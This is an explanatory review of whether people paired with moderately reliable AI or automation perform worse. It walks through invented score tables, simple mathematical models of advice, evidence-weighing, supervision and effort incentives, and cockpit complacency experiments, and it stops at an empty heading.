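# Is there a middle band of AI reliability where people working with AI do worse?

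## What the claim says and what would confirm it

Researchers who study how people work with machines have long suspected that automation causes the most trouble when it is good but not quite good enough. On this view, people stay alert when a machine is poor, but in a middle band of reliability they stop checking it even though it still fails. They then do worse than they would with a cruder machine, which they would keep checking, or with a better one, which would need less checking. Psychologists were already raising this idea about chemical plants and airliners in the 1980s.

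The worry is easiest to see with a car that steers itself almost all the time. Tesla's driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner sits behind the wheel. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes an owner who rode more than 2,700 miles, from California to South Carolina, without intervening. Some owners use the system for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but they remain responsible for the car on every trip. Tesla's product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, tells drivers to stay attentive and adds, "Do not become complacent." Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, pointed out that this duty extends to the 93-year-old in a Tesla advertisement; the drivers who most need such a system may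 be the least able to supervise it.

A writer at Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, was growing complacent after many trips of hundreds of miles with nothing to correct, despite having warned against complacency for a decade. According to the article, the system goes a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to make about six a year, without knowing when. Krikorian describes one such moment in *My Self-Driving Car Crash*. Neither account can show whether a less capable system would have left the driver safer, which is the comparison the claim makes.

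### Terms

*Reliability* is the share of cases, operating time or distance that the AI handles correctly without help. A *team* is a person and an AI producing one outcome together, in any arrangement. A team's score means little without two baselines, the *human alone* and the *AI alone*, each doing the same task.

People and AI share work in two main ways. In the *advice arrangement*, the person makes each decision and sees the AI's answer before or after forming a view, as when a radiologist reads a scan with software marking suspicious spots. In the *supervision arrangement*, the AI does the task while the person, like the Tesla owner, watches and is ready to step in when it fails. The difference matters because wrong advice does harm only if the person adopts it, whereas a supervised AI's error does harm unless the person stops it. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's failures that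 the person notices and corrects in time.

### Three claims under one name

"People do worse with a middling AI" can mean three things. The team may score below both the human alone and the AI alone (*worse than both*). It may score below the higher of these two baselines, though perhaps above the other (*worse than the better one*). Or, over some range, a more reliable AI may produce a lower team score than a less reliable one did (a *reversal*). A team that scores above both baselines shows *complementarity*. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this "synergy" and reserve "human augmentation" for the weaker result in which the team beats the human alone.

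The invented scores below show how much the three versions of the claim can differ. Four people each score 80 out of 100 when working alone. Each then works with three versions of an AI, which would score 60, 75 and 90 on their own.

| Team | With AI at 60 | With AI at 75 | With AI at 90 | Worse than both? | Worse than the better one? | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 72 | 78 | 86 | Never | Always | No |
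| Ben | 80 | 70 | 88 | At 75 | At 75 and 90 | Yes, from 60 to 75 |
| Carla | 88 | 84 | 93 | Never | Never | Yes, from 60 to 75 |
| Dan | 58 | 70 | 85 | At 60 and 75 | Always | No |

Ada's results always fall short of the better baseline, but they improve whenever the AI does. Her employer should let her work alone until the AI overtakes her, and then let the AI work alone. Carla beats both baselines at every level but does worse with the middle AI than with the weak one, so her employer should keep the team together and skip the upgrade from the weak AI to the middle one. Only Ben fits the popular picture, in which the middle AI gives worse results than a weaker or stronger one, and worse results than having no team.

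On a graph of score against AI reliability, the human alone is a flat line at 80 and the AI alone is a rising diagonal that crosses it. "Worse than both" means that the team's curve falls below both lines over some range of reliability. "Worse than the better one" means only that the curve stays below whichever line is higher, which is possible even if the curve rises throughout. This would happen if a person working with the AI always scored halfway between their solo score and the AI's. A reversal means that the team's score falls as reliability rises, whether that score is high or low. The full middle-band hypothesis requires the team's score to fall and then rise again.

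Dan's row shows that a team can do worse than both the person alone and the AI alone without a reversal, which is a drop in the team's score as the AI improves. Dan follows even poor advice, so he starts low and gains from each better version. Ben ignores the weak AI and keeps his unaided score of 80, then begins to trust the middle one and drops. If someone ignores a weak AI, as Ben does, and then scores below their unaided score with a better one, that is a reversal. So whether a score below the unaided one is evidence of a reversal depends largely on whether people really do ignore bad AI.

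A supervisor who only corrects an AI's failures cannot make the team do worse than the AI alone; for that, the supervisor's interventions must themselves do damage. A reversal, in which the team does worse after the AI improves, is still possible. Suppose a machine fails 100 times in some period and its supervisor catches 90 of the failures, which leaves 10. An improved machine fails 40 times, and a more relaxed supervisor catches half, which leaves 20. If the supervisor had still caught 80%, only 8 would have remained, fewer than before the upgrade despite the less careful supervision. A falling catch rate by itself is therefore weak evidence for a reversal, because it has to fall enough to outweigh the machine's improvement. Formal models make this condition exact.

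Discussions of the subject often skip this step, and the confusion goes back to the best-known early statement of the claim, Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). Norman wrote that automation had reached an "intermediate level of intelligence" and that designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. But the same paper reports that accident rates in modern aircraft had been falling and that most people credited automation, which does not fit the reversal his wording suggests. Norman was concerned with the failures that remained, which he blamed on poor feedback. In 1985 the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 compensated for a slow loss of power in one engine until it could compensate no further. The crew had no time left to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman reasoned that a human first officer at the controls would have remarked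 early on that the plane needed more and more correction.

Twenty-five years later, Norman (2014), in *The Human Side of Automation*, summed up the old paper as an argument that automation was "most dangerous when it was mostly there". Yet he also expected partial automation to make car accidents fewer but larger. Together, these views imply that people recover badly from rare failures. They don't settle whether total harm rises or falls in the middle band, which depends on how many small accidents one large accident outweighs.

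### Two meanings of "middle"

"Partial automation" can mean a machine that is moderately accurate, or one that does a moderate share of the task. Writers switch between the two meanings, often within a page.

The levels of driving automation describe how a system's design divides driving between the driver and the machine, not how well either does its part. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines these levels from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the driver must "constantly supervise" and must steer, brake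 or accelerate as needed to stay safe.

So Level 2 means that the system does a middling share of the driving, however good the software is. A system that drifts out of its lane every ten minutes counts as Level 2, and so does one that crosses a continent without the driver stepping in. If drivers handle the second system badly, the dangerous band lies near the top of the reliability scale, at thousands of miles per failure, rather than in the middle. A finding about an AI that gets three answers in four right may then have little bearing on it.

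*To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) mixes a claim about share, meaning how a task is divided between human and machine, with one about reliability. Its "cliff-edge" principle is that people should stay in active control until a machine can take over the whole task with perfect reliability, with no sharing of control in between. The reason given is partly about reliability, since people come to rely on an almost perfect machine and are then unready to take over. Comparing Level 2 cars with manual and driverless ones tests the claim about share, because the driver's role varies. Testing for a reversal, where people do worse as reliability improves, would mean comparing successive versions of a single Level 2 system, so that the driver's job stays the same while failures become rarer.

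### Complacency and automation bias

Nearly every account of why a person and a good machine might perform badly together includes two mechanisms. One is *complacency*, which means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in process control, where operators run industrial plants from a control room. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not effectively monitor automatic equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time, and that making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She drew on wartime and post-war vigilance experiments, in which even highly motivated people could not keep useful watch for more than about half an hour over a display where very little happened. Skills also fade with disuse, so an operator who does notice a fault may handle it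 like a novice.

*Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong answer, or missing something it did not flag, despite one's own evidence to the contrary. The term comes from research on pilots using cockpit aids. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention, and found both in experts as well as novices. "Complacency" fits better when someone is supervising a machine and "automation bias" when someone is taking its advice, but a radiologist who skims a scan because the software marked nothing shows both.

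Teams can also go wrong in ways other than these two mechanisms. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators trusted the computer too little. They went on making every decision themselves, and checking the computer was extra work, so its help made their results worse. A poor team score alone is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

### What a decisive test needs

A decisive test would measure the human alone, the AI alone and the team on the same cases, at three or more levels of AI reliability.

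People and the AI need to be tested on the same cases because people's accuracy can differ between tasks even when the AI's doesn't. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on two different tasks, with the same interface and pool of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, worse than the AI alone. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, better than either alone. The AI was the stronger partner in the first task and the weaker in the second, so nobody can say where the "middle" lies without knowing how good the person is. If the band could be moved to wherever bad results turned up, the hypothesis would be impossible to refute.

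An experiment needs at least three levels of reliability because two can miss a dip. An experimenter who tested Ben only with the AIs at 60 and 90 would see his performance rise from 80 to 88 and conclude that better machines help. Participants also need enough time with each machine to form habits around it, which is hard to arrange when failures are rare. If a system fails every few thousand miles, a laboratory session of a few hours will contain no natural failure, so the researcher has to plant one. Planting several makes the machine less reliable. The researcher also needs to choose the measure of success beforehand, because a team that makes fewer errors in total but more catastrophic ones can pass or fail depending on the measure.

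Most studies lack at least one of these parts, most often a score for the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Only 171 of those effects, fewer than one in ten, came with a score for the AI alone. The rest can show whether people did better with AI than without it, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone.

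A reversal is easier to establish in one respect, because it compares teams with one another and needs neither baseline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and assessed them less well, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Two levels of AI quality are enough to show a reversal, if teams do worse with the better AI. The middle-band hypothesis also requires performance to recover as the AI nears perfection, and testing that takes at least a third level.

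## What mathematical models predict

Researchers can use simple models to calculate how poorly people would have to use AI for each of the three versions of the claim to be true, but not to learn how people actually use it.

### Choosing between two answers

Take a yes-or-no question in the advice arrangement. The person forms an answer, sees the AI's answer and settles on one of them. When the two agree there is nothing to choose, so the team is right if both are right. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the person picks that one with some probability, q. So:

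team accuracy = P(both right) + P(disagree) × q

Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time and picks the correct answer in 70% of disagreements with the AI. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on the questions the person gets wrong. If the AI is right 60% of the time, both are right on 48% of questions and they disagree on 44%. The person resolves 70% of those disagreements correctly, which adds 30.8 points and gives a team score of 78.8%.

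| AI alone | Both right | Disagree | Team | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 44% | 78.8% | Human alone |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 86.4% | Team |
| 95% | 76% | 23% | 92.1% | AI alone |

With these numbers, the team beats both baselines only when the AI is between about 63% and 90% accurate. Below that range, the AI gives more wrong answers than the person can sort out, and above it, the AI is usually right when the person overrules it. The team therefore does best compared with its members in the middle, which is the opposite of the middle-band idea. The team's score also rises steadily with AI accuracy, by 0.38 points for each extra point, as long as q stays at 0.7.

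A q of 0.7 is too low to be useful with the 95% AI. The person and the AI disagree on 23 questions in 100, and the AI is right on 19 of those. Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would therefore have a q of 19/23, or 0.83, and would score 95%, so the person improves on the AI only if their q is above 0.83. If they always kept their own answer, their q would be 4/23, or 0.17, and they would score 80%. They would do worse than either the AI or they would alone only if their q fell below 0.17, which would mean choosing the wrong answer more often than if they had never seen the AI's.

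A team is unlikely to do worse than both the person and the AI by chance. Tossing a coin at each disagreement would still give 87.5% accuracy. A person who gives way on a random share of disagreements lands between the two baselines, whatever the share, so blind trust and blind distrust can each make a team worse than its better member but not worse than both. To do worse than both, the person has to choose wrongly in a systematic way, for instance because the AI's mistakes look more convincing than its correct answers. This happens most easily when the two are equally accurate. If both are 80% accurate, a q just under 0.5 is enough. If there is a band in which teams do worse than both, in this model it lies around the point where the AI becomes as accurate as the person.

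A reversal requires q to fall as the AI improves. Suppose the person who scored 86.4% with the 80% accurate AI gets one that is 85% accurate, and therefore starts accepting every answer. The team's score falls to 85%. If the new AI were 90% accurate, the team would score 90%, which is higher than before, even with the person accepting every answer.

The formula also holds when errors are not independent, but the result changes. People and machines tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so they disagree less often and have less to gain from their disagreements. If the person and the 80% AI were both right on 72% of questions rather than 64%, they would disagree on only 16%, and the same q would give a combined accuracy of 83.2% instead of 86.4%.

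### Weighing two bodies of evidence

People often blend an AI's opinion with their own instead of choosing between them, and they can then count shared evidence twice. For example, a doctor notices a shadow on a scan, and the AI flags the scan because of the same shadow. If the doctor treats the flag as an independent second opinion, the shadow gets too much weight in the diagnosis.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake. The person and the AI each have some of the many separate cues that bear on a yes-or-no question. Each one's *capability* is the total informativeness of its cues, and its accuracy working alone is Φ(√(capability ÷ 2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76.0%. *Overlap*, written λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.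 *Trust*, written β, is the weight the person puts on the AI's evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value.

The main theorem concerns a worker who ignores the overlap altogether and adds the AI's evidence to their own as if it were all new. Two thresholds, both multiples of the human's capability, then divide weak AIs from strong ones:

lower threshold = (β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β

upper threshold = (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) ÷ (4βλ)

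When the AI's capability is below a lower threshold, the human alone is most accurate. Between that threshold and an upper one, the human and AI together are most accurate, and above the upper one the AI alone is. The lower threshold is above zero only when λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, is greater than 1 − β/2, where β is how much the person trusts the AI. So if the person trusts the AI fully (β = 1), a weak AI makes them less accurate only when they already have more than half of its evidence.

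At an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, the thresholds are 0.80 and about 1.07 times the human's capability. For a human who scores 76.0% alone, the team is best only if the AI's own accuracy is between about 73.6% and 76.8%. At an overlap of 0.3, the team is best with any AI whose accuracy is between barely above chance and about 86%.

High overlap also limits how accurate the AI can be. If the human has 90% of the AI's cues, the AI can have at most 1/0.9 times as many cues as the human, which caps its accuracy at about 77.2% in this example. An AI far more accurate than its user must have many cues the user lacks, and therefore lower overlap, so the 0.9 case has little bearing on such systems.

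The model does predict the fall and recovery that the middle-band hypothesis requires. In the same example, the worker scores 76.0% with a worthless AI. As the AI improves to about 65%, the team's score falls to 75.1%. It then rises, returning to 76.0% when the AI reaches 73.6%. The loss is less than one point, and the whole dip occurs while the AI is weaker than the person. Giving the AI's evidence double weight lowers the team's minimum score to about 73.3%.

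Lower trust shrinks the harmful region. At half trust and the same overlap, the AI begins to help at 70.8% instead of 73.6%, because the worker gives the duplicated evidence less weight. Kong and colleagues conclude that some distrust can protect people who don't allow for overlap. A worker who allowed for it and weighted everything correctly would never do worse than either source alone. In the quiz data they applied the model to, overlap was around 0.1 and workers gave the AI about a quarter of the rational weight, far from the conditions that produce a dip.

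However badly the worker double-counts, this model rules out a team that is worse than both. A party's accuracy depends on the average strength of its evidence, m, divided by the standard deviation of that evidence, s. Suppose the worker gives the two bodies of evidence positive weights w₁ and w₂. The combined average is exactly w₁m₁ + w₂m₂. By the triangle inequality, the combined standard deviation is at most w₁s₁ + w₂s₂. The team's ratio is therefore at least

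(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂) ÷ (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂),

which is a weighted average of the human's ratio, m₁/s₁, and the AI's, m₂/s₂. A weighted average cannot be lower than the lower of its two parts. Double-counting can drag people below their own unaided score, but not below the AI's as well.

### No rule is safe everywhere

That guarantee depends on the model's assumption that the evidence follows a bell curve. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) drops this assumption and proves a much less reassuring result.

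Peng and colleagues study a setting where a human and an AI each give a probability, and a fixed rule turns each pair of probabilities into a yes or a no, for instance by averaging them or by going with whoever is more confident. Both parties are *calibrated*, which means, for example, that 80% of the patients to whom a doctor gives an 80% chance of illness are ill. They found that any rule that really combines the two opinions will, in some situation, do worse than both parties. The only rules that avoid this always follow the same party, with an exception for cases where the other party is completely certain.

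Their proof gives a recipe for building such a situation. Here is one with 34 patients.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate of illness | AI's estimate of illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | Ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | Ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 12 of them are, and gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of them are. Alone, the doctor and the AI each misjudge five patients. Averaging their estimates and treating anything above 50% as illness misjudges six, because it calls all six healthy patients ill. Going with the more confident of the two leads to the same six mistakes, and so does adding their log-odds, as the fully trusting worker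 does in the model by Kong and colleagues.

The two results are compatible because the triangle-inequality argument assumes that the evidence follows a joint bell curve, while the theorem covers every possible pattern. Those patterns include cases like the six healthy patients, where a particular pair of estimates means the blended answer is certainly wrong. The theorem proves that such patterns can exist, but doesn't show how common they are in practice.

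In the disagreement formula, q is 0.4 here, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss, because the doctor and the AI disagree on ten patients and the average of their estimates is right for four. Neither party's confidence reveals this, but a record of how the two behave together would. It would show that "80% from one and 40% from the other" always means healthy. Independent errors can also help, which is why juries and crowds can be more accurate than their individual members. The exception for certainty also allows a modest kind of teamwork, in which one party decides and the other overrules only obvious errors.

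### Watching a machine

The supervision arrangement calls for a different equation. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treated the test car and its safety driver as a single system, whose failures include the product of two rates: how often the automation fails and how often the driver fails to deal with it. If r is the machine's reliability and c is the catch rate,

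team failure rate = (1 − r) × (1 − c).

Koopman and Osyk added that supervision gets harder as the automation matures.

Differentiating the equation shows that a small improvement in reliability, r, raises the team's failure rate if the catch rate, c, falls by more than (1 − c) ÷ (1 − r) per unit of r. For the team to do worse, the share of failures that people miss has to grow by a larger factor than the machine's failures shrink. For example, if the machine fails half as often, the missed share must more than double.

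The harm from a less watchful supervisor is limited, because nobody can miss more than all of the machine's failures. A supervisor who catches 90% of failures misses 10%, and that share can grow at most tenfold. A new machine that fails less than a tenth as often is therefore safer than the old team even if the supervisor catches nothing. If the supervisor already catches less than 50%, halving the machine's failures can't increase the number that get through. A more reliable machine makes the team do worse only if the supervisor starts out good and the improvement is too small to make up for the drop in the catch rate.

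People can catch a smaller share of a machine's failures even when they pay just as much attention. Suppose a machine has 60 obvious failures and 40 subtle ones, and its supervisor catches all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones, or 80% overall. If engineers then fix the obvious failures, the catch rate drops to 50%, even though the supervisor is as careful as before and still misses 20.

Comparing the team with the human alone calls for one more number. If the unaided human fails at a rate h, the team matches the human when the catch rate is

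c = 1 − h ÷ (1 − r).

If a person doing the job alone fails in 1 case in 1,000 and the machine fails in 1 in 100, a person supervising the machine must catch 90% of its failures to do as well as they would alone. The catch rates in the table below are invented. For comparison, the human alone would fail 10 times in 10,000 cases.

| Machine fails | Failures per 10,000 cases | Catch rate that matches the human | Assumed catch rate | Failures left |
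|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 99% | 99.5% | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 90% | 80% | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0% | 10% | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The machine's failure rate falls tenfold with each row of the table, but the team's failure rate quadruples before it falls. The first machine is very unreliable, but its supervisor catches almost every failure. The second machine's supervisor still catches four failures in five, which would look respectable in most experiments, but the team fails twice as often as a person working without the machine.

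The band in which the team does worse than the human alone begins when people's catch rate falls below the rate the team needs to match the human. In the simplest case, people watch closely enough until the machine reaches a certain reliability, then stop watching. The team is then only as reliable as the machine, so the band lasts until the machine matches the human. For example, if the human alone fails once in 1,000 cases and people stop watching when the machine fails once in 100, the machine has to become ten times more reliable before the team is as safe as the human was. If people keep half their catch rate, the band ends sooner, when the machine fails twice in 1,000 cases. If they keep watching well until the machine matches the human, there is no band.

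None of this makes the team worse than the machine alone unless the supervisor also intervenes harmfully, such as by grabbing the wheel when the car was about to steer correctly. Suppose the machine fails once in 100 cases and the supervisor catches half of the failures. The team then does worse than the machine if the supervisor spoils more than about 1 in 200 of the cases the machine would have handled properly. This limit falls as machines improve, because the supervisor has fewer failures to catch. If the machine fails once in 10,000 cases, the limit is about 1 in 20,000.

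### Why a better machine can lower effort

The models described so far take the catch rate as given. Economists have tried to derive it, usually by assuming that attention takes effort and that people direct it where the benefit justifies the effort.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who wants to pick a good project. The AI identifies the best project with probability E. The worker can also investigate, and identifies a good project with a probability equal to their effort, e. If the AI has the final say, the employer uses the worker's finding only when the AI fails to identify a project. The worker's effort then matters with probability 1 − E, so the worker has less to gain from trying when the AI is better. The worker tries less because their work is less likely to be used, which is a rational response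 rather than a lapse of attention.

In the simplest version, the employer and the worker want the same thing, success is worth 1 to the worker and effort costs e²/2. The worker's best choice is e = 1 − E, and the chance of success is

E + (1 − E)² = 1 − E + E².

With no AI, the worker tries as hard as possible and always succeeds. With a perfect AI, the team also always succeeds. With an AI of intermediate reliability, the team does worse, and its success rate is lowest, at 75%, when the AI succeeds half the time. Of all the models here, this one shows the middle band most clearly. The team still never does worse than the AI alone.

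The share of cases that go wrong in this model is E × (1 − E), which is the supervision equation with a catch rate equal to the machine's failure rate. The worst point is at 50% reliability, far below that of a car that goes thousands of miles between failures, but higher stakes move it up. If success is worth 100 to the worker instead of 1, the worker makes a full effort until the machine fails less than once in 100 cases. The worst point then comes when the machine fails once in 200 cases. The worker catches half of those failures, so 1 case in 400 goes wrong. The "middle" can therefore be very near the top of the reliability scale when people have a lot to lose.

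The dip also depends on how strongly the worker's effort responds and how closely the worker's aims match the employer's. If the worker's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the employer as the best one, results worsen as the AI improves, until it succeeds 37.5% of the time. The employer is better off with no AI than with one that succeeds less than 75% of the time. If the favourite project is worth half as much as the best one or less, every improvement in the AI helps, because the employer loses less when the worker is idle. Athey and colleagues point out that an employer facing a dip might deliberately use an AI less reliable than the best available.

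Other models of advice give similar results. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same tension between an accurate AI and an engaged worker. In *Working with AI*, Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024) model a decision-maker driven by vanity and blame instead of laziness, who would rather the AI turned out wrong because its mistakes make them look superior or let them share the blame. Here too, a less accurate AI can improve the outcome, because the decision-maker relies on it less.

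If people put in less effort when they have an AI's help, the team can do worse than either the person or the AI alone, which the fixed-skill models rule out. The human-alone baseline measures someone doing the whole job, but a person who expects help may take a quicker first look. Suppose someone who scores 80% alone gets only 60% of first answers right when working with an AI that is 75% accurate, and then picks correctly in 60% of disagreements. They are both right on 45% of questions and disagree on another 45%, so the team scores 72%. That is below both the AI's score and the person's unaided score because the person's first answers were less accurate, even though they resolved disagreements better than chance.

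Employers could try to use pay to restore workers' effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies workers who correct an AI's output for an employer who can see how accurate the result is but not how hard they tried. If the AI errs with probability p, extra effort changes the result only in a fraction p of tasks. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy, keeping effort above a given level costs at least a constant divided by p. Cutting the AI's errors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies that minimum cost by 100. Better bonus schemes can slow this rise in cost but can't stop it as long as pay depends only on accuracy. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in which a rational manager may give up on supervision and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less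 reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI fail on purpose in a known fraction of tasks and pay workers a bonus for correcting these planted errors. Effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants and how large the bonus is, not on how often the AI fails by itself. With a planted error in every 20 tasks and a bonus worth 20 times the burden of full effort, the worker's best choice is to catch half of all errors, even if natural ones almost never occur. This assumes that workers can't tell planted errors from real ones, because if they can, they will put their effort only into the planted ones.

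The models differ on whether effort declines smoothly. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a 2026 paper on workers who decide whether to check an AI's output, the best amount of checking can jump between zero and a substantial level when the worker's ability to detect errors crosses a threshold. Two workers with nearly equal skill might therefore check very different amounts. If a small upgrade to the AI made checking drop this abruptly, it would easily meet the condition for a reversal, because the share of AI errors that workers miss would rise sharply while the number of errors barely changed.

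People who rely on AI can lose skill as well as put in less effort. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work themselves to stay able to work without the AI. The share is γ ÷ (φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate at which people learn from failures and γ is the rate at which unused skill erodes. If φ is ten times γ, people must handle half of all cases when the AI fails 1 time in 10, and 91% of them when it fails 1 time in 100. By this formula, people need to handle a larger share of cases as the AI improves, so if an organisation instead hands more work to the AI, its supervisors will lose skill and catch fewer failures even when they are trying.

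### Which version each model allows

In most of the models, a team can do worse than its better member, and in several, a more reliable AI can make the team do worse. For the team to do worse than both members, there must also be systematically bad choices, an unfavorable pattern of evidence, harmful interventions, or a person who has stopped doing their own share of the work.

| Model | Worse than both | Worse than the better one | Reversal |
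|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | Only if the person chooses worse than by always following the less accurate party | Yes | Only if q falls as the AI improves |
| The same, with a lazier first look | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighing evidence (Kong and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, if overlap is high and the person ignores it |
| Any fixed combining rule (Peng and colleagues) | Yes, in some situations | Yes, in some situations | Outside the model |
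| Supervision | Only if interventions do harm | Yes | Yes, if the missed share grows faster than failures shrink |
| Effort, with the AI deciding first (Athey and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, if effort responds strongly enough |

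## Experiments that vary the machine's reliability

The models do not specify what share of a machine's failures people catch, or how often people pick the right answer when they and the machine disagree. A better machine does harm only if one of these rates falls far enough as the machine improves. To find out whether that happens, researchers have to give similar people machines of differing reliability and compare the results.

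### Watching for a machine's failures

In the classic experiment on supervision, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main version, people kept a target centred and balanced fuel between tanks by hand, while software monitored a set of gauges and fixed any fault it detected.

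*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 people, describes this set-up in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants the software always handled 14 of them (87.5% reliability), which left two for the person to find. For others it always handled nine (56.25%), which left seven. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels from block to block. Participants had ten seconds to respond to each fault the software missed. The researchers warned everyone that the software was not completely reliable.

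People whose software alternated in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of its failures. People whose software stayed equally reliable throughout caught far fewer, and the gap was significant from the second block onwards. The researchers suggested that people form an early view of an unchanging machine and then stop revising it. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off, so people had to catch all 16 faults in each block themselves. The people used to unchanging software improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the others.

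That is good evidence of complacency. To test the middle-band hypothesis, though, we need to compare the two groups with unchanging software. To their surprise, the researchers found no significant difference in the share of failures these groups caught. If both groups caught the same share, c, the supervision equation gives 2 × (1 − c) missed failures per block with the better machine and 7 × (1 − c) with the worse one, which is three and a half times as many.

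The more reliable machine could have produced more uncorrected faults only if its supervisors had missed more than three and a half times the share of failures that the other group missed. That is impossible if the other group missed more than two failures in seven, which it almost certainly did, because detection was so low in both groups. So there was no reversal between 56% and 87.5% reliability. With 24 people spread over four groups, the experiment had little power to detect a modest difference in catch rates, but a modest difference would not have been enough to cause a reversal.

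A comparison with people working alone supports the same conclusion. All the participants had detected a high share of faults when they practised the job by hand. If that share was, say, 90%, a person working alone would miss 1.6 faults in 16. Someone supervising the 87.5% machine would match this by catching only 20% of the faults it missed, while someone supervising the 56.25% machine would have to catch 77%. People therefore probably did worse with the 56.25% machine than they would have alone, but not with the 87.5% machine.

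The alternating software complicates this a little, because it may have given a better result than the steady 87.5% machine despite averaging only 72% reliability. It left 4.5 faults per block, of which its supervisors missed fewer than one. Someone supervising the steady machine would have had to catch at least 55% of its failures to do as well. But any benefit would have come from the variation, because the two steady groups taken together had the same average reliability as the alternating groups, yet the steady groups and their software did worse overall.

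The effect also depended on people having other tasks to do. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the gauges to watch, the participants caught nearly all the failures, and changes in reliability made no difference. Inattention to the gauges therefore seems to be at least partly a decision about where to direct attention.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) adds support for that reading. Schuler pooled earlier experiments in which people could either accept an automated alarm or check it against other information. As alarms became more trustworthy, people accepted more of them without checking. They also checked less when the machine was silent if its silence had usually been right. This decline was somewhat steeper than the one for alarms, although the difference was marginal (p = 0.08). In Schuler's own experiments, people looked for threats in images with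 an imperfect aid while also keeping a moving target centred. They accepted some loss of accuracy in finding threats so they could give the target more attention. That can be a sensible trade if both jobs matter, but it will look like a failure in a study that scores only threat detection.

In these cockpit experiments even the better machine missed one fault in eight, which makes it far less reliable than an airliner's autopilot. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would persist at 99% reliability and above. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested machines with more realistic reliability. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Their monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable, as they gained experience with it, and as the displays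 became harder to monitor. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, found the same pattern, and also found that people who reported more trust in automation and more frequent use of it were poorer monitors overall.

The catch rate fell here as the machine improved, but that doesn't show that total failures rose. Part of the research measured whether people noticed a single failure over three sessions, which holds the number of failures fixed. Such a test measures how people respond when a failure occurs, but doesn't account for the failures that a more reliable machine avoids.

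Bailey and Scerbo's results greatly strengthen one half of the reversal argument, the claim that people catch a smaller share of a machine's failures as it becomes more reliable. But a large enough cut in failures outweighs even a total loss of attention, unless people were excellent at catching failures to begin with. The cockpit studies found few such people among those who had other work to do and a machine whose reliability stayed constant.

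### Advice from better and worse aids

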